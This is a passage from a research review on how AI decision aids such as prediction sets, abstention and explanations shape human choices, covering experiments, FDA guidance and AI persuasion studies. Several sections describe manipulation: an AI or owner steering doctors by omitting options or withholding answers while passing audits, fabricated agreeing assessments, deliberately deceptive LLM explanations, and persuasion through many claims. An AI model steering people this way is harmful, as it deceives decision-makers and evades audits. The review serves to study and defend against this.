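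The cut-off determines how much choice people have, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a fast way to find the best one. They set it using 120 photographs, which gives 120 possible cut-offs, and testing each separately would take many answers. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set containing it, and that someone who fails with a set containing the right answer would also have failed with a larger one. One answer therefore gives information about many cut-offs. The method starts with the middle cut-off, and it typically takes about seven answers, rather than 120, to get some information about all of them.

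While the method is learning, people make some mistakes that the best cut-off would have prevented. With m possible cut-offs, the expected number of these mistakes after t answers is at most of the order of

√(t × log m × log T),

where T is the planned number of answers. For a standard method, m takes the place of log m.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same photograph for the first time with two different sets. When the sets contained the right answer, people did better on average with smaller ones, except on very easy photographs. When the researchers scrambled the data to break this pattern for every photograph, one version of their method still found a cut-off whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best.

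This experiment clearly shows that improving decisions is different from reducing the AI's influence, because people got more answers right when they had less freedom to disagree with the AI. However, the participants were members of the public looking at blurry pictures, and they had no information that the AI lacked. A strict system would stop a doctor from choosing a diagnosis outside the set even when she had a good reason to, such as having noticed a swollen leg that the AI didn't know about.

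### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended strict sets to a task in which each decision affects the next. In its experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one tile, and the other fires could then spread at random to nearby trees.

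An AI trained on the game gave each burning tile a score, scaled so that the best tile had 1 and the worst 0. Players could choose any tile a for which

score(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε,

and the game greyed out the rest. W is a small random bonus, usually about 0.01, and ε determines how much freedom the player has. If we ignore W and set ε at 0.1, a tile that scores 0.95 is available and one that scores 0.88 is not. At ε = 0 the player can choose only the AI's favourite, and at ε = 1 she can choose any burning tile.

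The random bonus prevents small changes in ε from causing sudden jumps in average performance, which makes the best ε easier to find. The researchers' search method tests the midpoint of each part of the range, discards the parts that perform badly and divides the others in half.

Players did best with ε at around 0.1, scoring on average 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Each tile that caught fire scored minus one, so these percentages presumably measure the reduction in burned tiles. If so, for every 100 tiles that people lost alone, the AI would have lost about 72 and people with sets about 70. The AI alone therefore achieved nearly all the improvement over unaided play, and the players' own choices added a little more.

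The 2.31% figure comes from the best of dozens of values of ε, so luck may have inflated it. But the advantage over the AI was also statistically significant when Straitouri and colleagues combined the results for values from 0.08 to 0.12. They point out that a well-chosen ε should never do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, because ε can be set to give the person full freedom or the AI full control. This depends on finding the right value for the people and situations the system will be used with, and they tested only one simple game.

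The wildfire game shows that, even under strong AI control, people can improve on an AI's top choice when they choose among options that the AI scored almost equally. The players could not reject the AI's advice, so we can't use the game to judge how persuasive a set is.

### What a set leaves unclear

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that there is no single correct way to use a prediction set. If a doctor has a calibrated probability for each diagnosis and no other information, she can work out which treatment has the best expected result. A prediction set does not include how likely each diagnosis in it is, so she has to judge that herself.

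Suppose a doctor thinks that diagnosis A has a probability of 1/2, B of 1/3 and C of 1/6. A system shows her the set {B, C}, with a note that its sets contain the right answer 95% of the time. She might split the 95% between B and C in proportion to her original beliefs, which gives about 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Another doctor might give B and C 50% each and rule out A. A very cautious doctor might ignore probabilities and choose the treatment with the least bad outcome if either B or C is true. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this last approach is best for someone who wants to limit the worst case and knows nothing else. A doctor who has seen how often B and C were right in past cases with the same set might do something different.

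This vagueness is partly an advantage for limiting influence, because people must use their own judgement to choose among the options in a set, whereas a ranking already orders the options for them. Hullman and colleagues also suggest that seeing several possibilities may encourage broader thinking, and that people who tend to round high probabilities up to certainty may vary their decisions more when they see sets. But a doctor needs some relevant knowledge to choose well among the options, and if the AI has all the useful information, hiding which option it ranks highest leaves her guessing.

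The guarantee is also easy to misunderstand. It covers how often sets contain the right answer across all cases, not how likely a particular set is to contain it. A system could include the right answer for 95% of common cases and 45% of unusual ones, and still reach 90% overall if one case in ten was unusual. Cresswell and colleagues' screens made this mistake likely. An example screen from the emotions task gives "a 92% probability" that the answer is one of those listed. The same figure appeared with small and large sets, though the researchers warn that the guarantee may not hold for large sets considered separately.

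The guarantee also doesn't account for information that only the person has. A doctor with extra evidence could adjust a probability, but if a set leaves out the diagnosis her evidence supports, she can't tell whether that diagnosis narrowly missed the cut-off or scored almost zero.

Hullman and colleagues note that the measured benefits of conformal sets over simpler lists have been small. They cite an image-labelling experiment that compared conformal sets with scored lists of top answers. Even on unfamiliar images, where the sets had their biggest advantage, people were only 4 percentage points more accurate with them. This comparison is closer to the choice between sets and rankings than Cresswell and colleagues' experiment was. But the sets also varied in size and had no scores, so we can't attribute the difference to hiding the order.

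Participants in the same line of research described two ways of using a set. Some decided on an answer and then checked whether it was in the set, which gave the AI a chance to correct them. Others read the set first and considered only the options in it. Two people can therefore choose the same answer from the same set even though the AI influenced them to very different degrees.

Hullman and colleagues also give the example of melanoma, which a doctor may be right to test for even if a less serious condition is more likely. A set that includes melanoma reminds her of the danger, but doesn't show how urgent the test is.

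### Influence by exclusion

*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) argues that control over which options people see is a form of power, separate from the power to choose among them. It defines selection power as the ability to shape the possible options, decide which of them to show, and frame the reasons for each. An AI with this power can follow every rule about the options it shows and still steer the result by leaving out a good one.

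A clinic owner who wants fewer scans for blood clots could move the clot to the bottom of a ranking, but the doctor would still see it. With an unordered set, the owner could leave it out. The doctor could then still choose the clot under a lenient system if she thought of it, but under a strict system she couldn't choose it at all. In this respect an unordered set gives the owner more influence than a ranking, even though it has fewer possible versions.

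Requiring the system to show at least two options would prevent it from recommending just one, but it could still steer the decision. With four possible diagnoses, it could choose among 11 sets of two or more. To push a doctor towards pneumonia, the system's owner could have it show pneumonia alongside lung cancer for a patient who obviously is unlikely to have cancer, and leave out the only serious alternative. The doctor would still seem to have a choice.

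Checking the 90% guarantee might not reveal this. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a clot. A system could leave the clot out of every set, include the right diagnosis for the other 900 patients, and still be 90% accurate by the usual measure. An auditor would have to check accuracy for each diagnosis separately. Even that might fail, because doctors who never see "clot" in a set may not order the scans that would show who had one. Some newer methods provide guarantees for particular groups of cases, but they need more data, and a dishonest owner could choose not to use them.

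De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose taking selection away from the AI. In their design, a fixed program draws up a long list of options, and the AI scores each one and writes reasons for and against it. A second fixed program then chooses which options to show, using the scores, limits on similar options and a lottery, and puts them in random order.

The design was tested in simulations of 15 financial tasks, with five kinds of attempt to bias the result. Attempts to influence the order never succeeded, as expected when the order is random. Attempts to exaggerate the scores of chosen options succeeded 83% of the time on average, while attempts to set every score just above the minimum for inclusion succeeded 75% of the time. Attempts to slant the written reasons succeeded 30% of the time. Overall, 45% of attempts succeeded even with all the safeguards in place.

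These were small simulations without human participants. An attack counted as successful if it biased what the system would have shown without triggering a block, so the figures don't measure how often a person would have made a worse decision. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz did not test attempts to remove options from the initial list, because the AI in their design cannot change it. But the AI's scores still affected which options survived the later steps. Scores also determine which options appear in a conformal set, even though people don't see the scores.

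Getting the list of options from a source other than the AI would help more than hiding the order. For example, a hospital could require that every set for a patient with chest symptoms include the conditions most dangerous to miss, however the AI scores them. This would make the sets longer and might lead to unnecessary tests, so it makes most sense where the list is short and a missed option could be fatal.

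### US rules on lists and single recommendations

American regulators have had to decide whether a list of options leaves the decision to the doctor. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical software from regulation as a device, though not software that analyses medical images. Under the law's third and fourth conditions, exempt software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and must let her independently review the basis for them so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

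In its 2022 guidance on this law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that software qualified for the exemption if it offered several options, but not if it gave one specific answer. The FDA cited automation bias as a reason for this distinction. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics objected that the distinction forced developers to invent options even when medical guidelines clearly pointed to one treatment.

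The FDA changed its position in January 2026. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was issued on January 29 and replaces a January 6 version. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the guidance does not define "clinically appropriate".

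The general rule is still somewhat confusing. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that both the 2022 and 2026 versions exclude software that provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". But the 2026 version drops the 2022 wording that contrasted a single output with a list of options. The law firm Cooley still put the issue in the title of its 2026 analysis, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*.

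The guidance does not seem to treat order as important. CITI Program, a training provider, says that both plain and prioritised lists of diagnoses or treatments typically meet the third condition. A vendor can therefore show a ranking with an obvious favourite and still have it count as a list.

Some scores can qualify too. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* gives the example of software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established data such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure. The same software would become a regulated device if it used unvalidated data or predicted an imminent event. The distinction depends on the evidence behind the score and how soon the event might happen, not on how many values the score can take.

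The experiments give some support to the critics of the 2022 rule. A conformal set with one member is a single recommendation, and such sets helped people most. Adding a second option just to satisfy a regulator would make such a set less useful without giving the doctor a real choice. But the 2026 exception depends on someone deciding that only one option is appropriate. If the vendor decides, the doctor may never learn which alternatives it considered.

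## Giving no answer on some cases

A system can also abstain, leaving some cases entirely to people. In several experiments, people made better decisions when an AI withheld some of its answers. Abstention is less reliable as a way to limit the AI's influence, because people may follow its advice more closely when it is rarer, and because they can draw conclusions from the lack of an answer.

### Coverage and accuracy

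The usual rule is to answer only when the system's confidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the answers more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of cases the system answers.

Suppose a system answers yes or no to "Is it pneumonia?" for 1,000 patients, and its confidence is the calibrated probability that its answer is right. It is 95% confident on 400 patients, 85% on 300, 70% on 200 and 55% on 100. Doctors working alone would be right for 90%, 82%, 75% and 65% of the patients in these groups, respectively. The figures in the table are for doctors who accept every answer the system gives.

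| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Doctors' accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% | – | 83% |
| 60% | 90% | 86% | 65% | 84% |
| 80% | 70% | 91% | 72% | 85% |
| 90% | 40% | 95% | 77% | 84% |

Doctors alone would be right on 82% of all 1,000 patients, so the cases the system leaves to them are harder than average. A threshold of 80% is best here. At 90%, the system also abstains on the 300 patients for whom it would have been right more often than the doctors. A vendor can improve the figure in the third column by having the system answer fewer cases, so that figure means little without the share of cases answered.

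*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind that finds animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The system passes an image to a person when the AI's score for that image falls between two cut-offs, which the researchers chose to maximise accuracy while limiting how many images people had to check. It passed on about 1% of roughly 150,000 images. The AI was right on 97.8% of the others, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it passed on.

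### When advice does harm

A system may have reason to withhold an answer even when it is fairly confident. It might be 85% confident about patients on whom the doctor would do better alone, or the doctor might give its answer too much weight. An answer with 60% confidence can be worth giving to someone who would otherwise guess. Withholding answers to avoid harm therefore requires predicting what the person will do with the advice, whereas an estimate of the system's own accuracy is enough for withholding them when it is unsure.

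Advice can do harm by changing what people stand to lose. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble has a cost c₁, and releasing someone who commits a crime or misses the hearing has a cost c₂. As with loans, these costs set the cut-off, and she should release the defendant if she puts the risk at or below c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If an algorithm has recommended detention, a release that goes wrong also costs her Δ, perhaps in the form of public criticism. She now releases the defendant only if the risk is at or below

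c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

When all three costs are equal, her limit falls from 50% to 33%. Suppose she puts the risk at 40% after taking the recommendation into account. She would release the defendant if she could disagree freely, but she detains him to protect herself. She would do this even if her estimate were accurate, so better calibration or training would not help. The pressure probably pushes mostly toward detention, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done.

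McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every yes-or-no recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. One remedy is to recommend detention less often, and another is to add a neutral third message. If disagreement carries no penalty after a neutral message, the three messages can always be used in a way that does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone.

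Giving no score can help even when the judge would otherwise see a full one, because she may read a high score as a recommendation to detain. The algorithm can withhold scores in the middle of the range, which is a form of coarsening. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the right decision for defendants with these scores depends almost entirely on the judge's own evidence. The harm from losing information grows with the cube of the width of the withheld range, while the benefit of removing the pressure to follow a recommendation at first grows in proportion to the width, so withholding a narrow enough range helps. If the judge felt no such pressure, withholding scores would only make her decisions worse.

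### The hiring experiment

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested an algorithm that gave no answer on some cases. The 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. They knew only each applicant's role, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Perfect use of either piece of information alone would make 76% of decisions correct.

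| Advice | Silent on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 69.5% |
| Best guess for each type | Nobody | 76.2% |
| Best guess, with some silence | Types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best guess for non-engineers, with some silence | Types B and C | 80.1% |
| Best guess for non-engineers | Nobody | 81.6% |

Withholding the algorithm's best guess in some cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points. The algorithm gave no advice on types B and C because anyone who knew the role could do better than its best guess by hiring the engineers and sales applicants and rejecting the rest. Uncertainty was not the reason, since the best guess would have been right for 80% of types B and C, but for only 60% of types A and E, on which the algorithm did give advice.

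Changing the advice helped more than withholding it. The most successful algorithm advised against hiring type E applicants, which was wrong for most of them but right for most of those who weren't engineers. Participants would have made only 72% of decisions correctly if they had always followed it. It worked because they often overrode it for engineers. Their decisions were better with this algorithm than with the simple best guess, even though they went against the advice in 26% of cases with this algorithm and 20% with the best guess.

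A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the fourth format in the table, making one mistake in 25. Real participants did no better with the fourth format than with the fifth, possibly because the fourth was more complicated. Of the 961 who received advice, 376 misunderstood something about their algorithm even though its rules were on the screen. The experiment did not test the effect of pressure, because participants lost nothing extra if they disagreed with the algorithm and were wrong.

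### Telling people that the AI has abstained

When a system abstains, it can show nothing, show a notice that it has abstained, or show its uncertain guess anyway. Bondi and colleagues tested these options on 198 people, who each looked for animals in 80 photographs on which the AI had abstained. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred to them. They may have concentrated harder after seeing the message because they expected a difficult image, but the researchers did not measure how long they took.

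Showing participants the AI's guess reduced their accuracy. When they saw the guess without a notice, their accuracy rose 5.1 points if the AI was right and fell 8.7 points if it was wrong. People and the AI tended to find the same images difficult, so participants often already agreed with the AI's correct guesses and were often unsure when it guessed wrong.

The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was right on half of them. At its real accuracy of 57.7% on such images, showing its guess would have lowered people's accuracy by about 0.7 points rather than 1.8, by a rough calculation. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every task, but this is one of the few experiments in which showing people less both improved their decisions and reduced the AI's influence.

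### Rare advice carries more weight

A system can also be trained to give or withhold advice depending on the person's own first answer. In an experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online workers estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. A program trained on earlier participants' estimates was then meant to show them an algorithm's estimate only when that estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than their own.

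The program gave advice in 37% of cases. With this selective advice, participants scored 0.781 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 when they always saw advice and 0.719 when they never did. Withholding advice at random gave 0.755, so the improvement over constant advice came from choosing the right cases. With selective advice, participants rated fewer harmless defendants as high risk, but they missed 51% of those who went on to break their release terms, up from 42% with constant advice.

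Participants moved 81% of the way to the algorithm's figure when advice was selective, and only 32% when it was constant. Multiplying these by the share of cases with advice gives about 30% and 32%, so withholding advice in nearly two-thirds of cases hardly reduced its average influence. Noti and Chen call the stronger response to rarer advice a scarcity effect. Among people who received advice at random, those who happened to see less of it also followed it more.

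Constant advice also changed what people thought before they saw the algorithm's next figure, an effect these percentages don't measure. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and people who always saw its figures almost stopped giving zero themselves. People with selective advice still gave a zero in 11% of cases, about as often as people with no advice, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Selective advice therefore seems to preserve independent judgement better, even though each piece of advice has more effect.

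### AI that comments on some mammograms

Germany's breast cancer screening programme has used selective answers on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI marks the scans it finds clearly unsuspicious as "normal". If it finds a scan highly suspicious, it shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the scan harmless. It gives no output on the remaining scans. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* had earlier simulated a similar design on past scans. In that design, radiologists judged both the suspicious and the uncertain scans without seeing the AI's classification.

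When at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They also called back slightly fewer women for further tests, though chance could explain that difference. Late alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists used the AI mainly for scans marked "normal". Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but that is less certain than random assignment.

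Before making a first judgement, the radiologist sees each scan either marked "normal" or unmarked. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 scans marked "normal" and 1 in 64 of the others, so the lack of a mark is a strong signal that a scan needs attention. Radiologists seem to have responded to that signal. They spent a median of 30 seconds on scans with neither a mark nor an alert, compared with 16 seconds on those marked "normal".

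The mark may also have made radiologists miss some cancers. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI considered normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. The counts are small and the groups differed in other ways, so this is only a hint of automation bias. Eisemann and colleagues say the mark may exploit automation bias to reduce false alarms.

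### Steering by silence

The meaning of a blank depends on the rule that produced it. In the German system, a blank before the radiologist's first judgement means "not clearly normal", but the absence of an alert afterwards may reassure the radiologist that nothing is wrong. The crew in the Detroit crash mistook the lack of a warning for reassurance when their warning system failed. A visible notice that the AI could not judge a case would at least distinguish that case from one the AI considered normal.

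An owner can also exploit what people have learned to expect when a system gives no answer. Suppose an honest system gives no answer for 200 of 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a blood clot. Doctors learn that patients without an answer have a 10% risk of a clot, and they order scans only when the risk is above 15%. To save money, the clinic's owner has the system withhold answers for another 50 patients, 40 of whom have a clot. Now 60 of the 250 patients without an answer (24%) have a clot, but doctors who still assume a 10% risk will scan none of them. The share of patients who get an answer has fallen only from 80% to 75%. If the doctors became suspicious and scanned everyone without an answer, they would find the clots but also scan 190 people who had none.

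A rule fixed in advance would make this harder, especially if an auditor checked coverage separately for patients with and without each disease. Noti and Chen kept the program that decides when to advise separate from the one that estimates risk, so that the risk estimates would not be made less accurate in order to influence people. This separation would not stop an owner from biasing the first program, or a dishonest system from reporting middling scores to avoid giving advice.

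A stronger safeguard is to select the silent cases at random, outside the system's control, and require an answer on all the others. Silence then carries no information about the patient, and the auditor can compare similar cases with and without advice. But random silence loses the benefit of choosing cases well, and in Noti and Chen's experiment it was worse than constant advice, so it makes most sense as a check on a small share of cases. Keeping a record of the withheld answers would also help. The German researchers could compare cancers among "normal" scans only because the AI had assessed every woman's scan, including scans read by radiologists who did not use it.

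### Combining judgements made separately

Another option is to show people no advice at all and combine their judgement with the AI's afterwards. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a simple version. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. If a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

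pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p).

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. With p at 75% and q at 80%, the result is about 86%. Real gains are smaller because people and AIs often make the same mistakes.

Berger and colleagues applied this method to ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It was more accurate in all ten than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. However, it needed a second person in about a fifth to a half of cases, and the people receiving advice had no such help, so some of the gain may come from the extra human opinion. The researchers also simulated the process by pairing past answers.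 In real use, the second person would know they were being consulted because of a disagreement, and might judge differently.

Having a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI removed the AI's influence on people's thinking but increased its influence on the outcome. When people received advice that contradicted their first answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. When a second person settled the disagreement, the AI's answer became the final answer 71% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong. Across all cases, the AI's answer replaced the first person's about 22% of the time, compared with 10% when people received advice. The method improved accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving advice.

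It does, however, limit what a hostile AI can do, because the AI's answer prevails only if at least one person who hasn't seen it agrees. Suppose people are right 75% of the time, their errors are independent, and the AI always gives the wrong answer. The result is right only if both people are, so it is wrong 44% of the time. Under advice, if the AI persuades 20% of the people who start out right to change their minds, the result is wrong 40% of the time. Advice looks slightly safer at that rate, but keeping the judgements separate is safer if the AI persuades more than 25%, because a more persuasive AI does no more damage when people can't see its answer.

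## Bare answers against explained answers

A system can also leave out its reasons, so that a doctor sees only "pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia, because the right lung is cloudy on the X-ray". In most experiments, reasons and supporting detail made people more likely to follow an answer, including when it was wrong. But bare answers also influenced people a lot, and they give people no reasons to check.

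### The used-car experiment

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professionals. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs and specifications such as mileage and equipment. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand.

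The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, which judged each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the separate photo and specification assessments. Half the participants in each condition also saw written explanations, which made four groups of 60. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time.

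| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Overall, participants who saw the separate assessments followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, against 69.8% without them) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%). They followed the AI more without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time, showing the assessments would reduce their accuracy.

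Written explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice by a similar amount, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice only a little less often, 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, and that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, which was statistically significant.

The bare verdict had the least influence in this experiment and led to the worst decisions. Participants overrode the AI in 31% of cases, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those. Like the loan specialists, they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

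### Why agreement persuaded people

The extra influence came from cars whose photo and specification assessments agreed. For these cars, showing the assessments raised how often people followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered how often they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

Agreement is often a good reason for confidence. If two advisers are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then when they agree they are right with probability

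0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%.

But Mishra and colleagues had balanced the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants therefore couldn't use agreement or disagreement to judge whether the verdict was correct. They were right not to react to disagreement, but they should have ignored agreement too.

Participants may have treated the two assessments as independent, although both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake about a car from its photographs and from its specifications. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people treat agreement between dependent sources as confirmation even after learning that only independent support should count. Another possible explanation is herding, in which people go along with an apparent majority despite their own doubts. The experiment can't distinguish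 between these explanations. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that agreement meant nothing. The figures for cases where the assessments agreed on wrong advice come from only eight cars, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

A system's owner could exploit this by having one model produce several apparently separate assessments that always agree. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the assessments only when they conflict. That would remove the persuasive display, but regular users might learn to infer agreement when no assessments appear, much as a radiologist can infer something from the absence of a mark on a mammogram.

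### Explanations written to deceive

The wrong advice about cars consisted of honest mistakes, but *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate deception. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback on each one and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only a label marking the headline true or false. Others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. Both groups got a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

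| Type of headline | Effect of a false label alone | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The figures are changes in belief on the five-point scale. For both kinds of headline, the bare label accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. Leaving out the explanations would have weakened the deception, but most of it would have remained.

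People who trusted AI more were more affected by bare false labels, but trust made no significant difference to the extra effect of an explanation. This may be because a bare label relies on trust in its source, while an explanation also gives sceptical readers something to consider. Scores on a test of reflective thinking did not predict who resisted either kind of deception. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

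Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false stories may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest feedback more often confirmed what people already thought, so they had less reason to change their ratings.

The quality of the argument also mattered. Danry and colleagues distinguished logically valid explanations, which would prove the label right if their stated facts were true, from invalid ones, which only seemed to support it. When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, belief was 0.35 points lower if the explanation was invalid, which is about as much as deceptive explanations added on average. The difference was not significant for true headlines. At least some people can apparently spot a bad argument, but they can't do this when they see only a label.

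### What makes AI text persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by AI. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

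Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model. More than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument to fit people's moral values worked less well than that general instruction. Tailoring the arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points.

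The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of its effect. Each extra claim was associated with a further change of 0.30 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. But Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned strategies and training methods, not the number of claims, so other features of fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect.

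Models that made more claims also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not significantly change how persuasive it was, so false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The pattern also held among human persuaders, and it accounted for much of AI's advantage over them. These results suggest that people often give false claims about as much weight as true ones.

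Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions as Hackenburg and colleagues and counted 2.01 claims per message, almost three times as many as they found. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled. The study also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. AI can also influence what people do, not just what they say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on measures such as donations and effort spent raising money.

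An AI limited to a verdict could not make many claims or answer objections, so it would lose its most effective known means of persuasion. But these studies don't show that its influence would be small. The average condition in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had 5.6 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the claims would account for only about 1.7 of those points. This is a crude extrapolation, because even a conversation without factual claims contains far more than a verdict, so experiments with short answers are a better guide.

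### Short answers can be enough

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 participants whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some saw only ChatGPT's one-sentence recommendation, and others also saw its supporting argument.

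| Advice from ChatGPT | Approved of pushing after advice in favour | Approved of pushing after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Recommendation with argument | 70% | 27% |

Removing the argument did not make the advice less influential. The small differences between the rows could be due to chance, and the pattern was similar when the researchers attributed the same advice to an unnamed moral adviser. People who followed ChatGPT's bare recommendation rated its plausibility at 3.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.3 among those who followed the full version. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that relieves them of a painful choice. Every participant got advice, so the experiment measures the gap between opposite recommendations rather than how far each one moved people from their own view.

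This seems to conflict with the headline experiment, where explanations increased the effect of a false label by more than 40%. The results may differ because an explanation of a headline often includes new facts, while an argument about a moral dilemma can only offer considerations people may already have in mind.

Voice assistants usually give one short answer to a question. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied how these assistants influence voting, using a simulated version of Amazon's Alexa. The participants were 1,138 American voters who knew almost nothing about the candidates in Australia's 2019 election. They read neutral biographies, chose questions from a list and heard answers of a sentence or two. For example, they might hear that one candidate wanted closer ties with the United States and the other wanted more trade with Russia and China.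 The researchers swapped the names for different groups, so the candidates' real policies could not explain the results.

One biased answer increased the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate by 43.8%. If 50 people in 100 supported the candidate beforehand, about 72 would afterwards. Only 4.9% of those who heard a single biased answer reported noticing bias. Six answers with the same bias produced a larger increase of 65.8%, but 40.7% of people noticed the bias. When one of the six favoured the other candidate, the increase was 50.0% and only 7.1% noticed.

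These large changes in votes came from fairly modest changes in opinion. On a scale from −5 to +5, one answer moved the average preference by about 1.1 points. Many participants were probably close to undecided, so a small shift was enough to change their vote.

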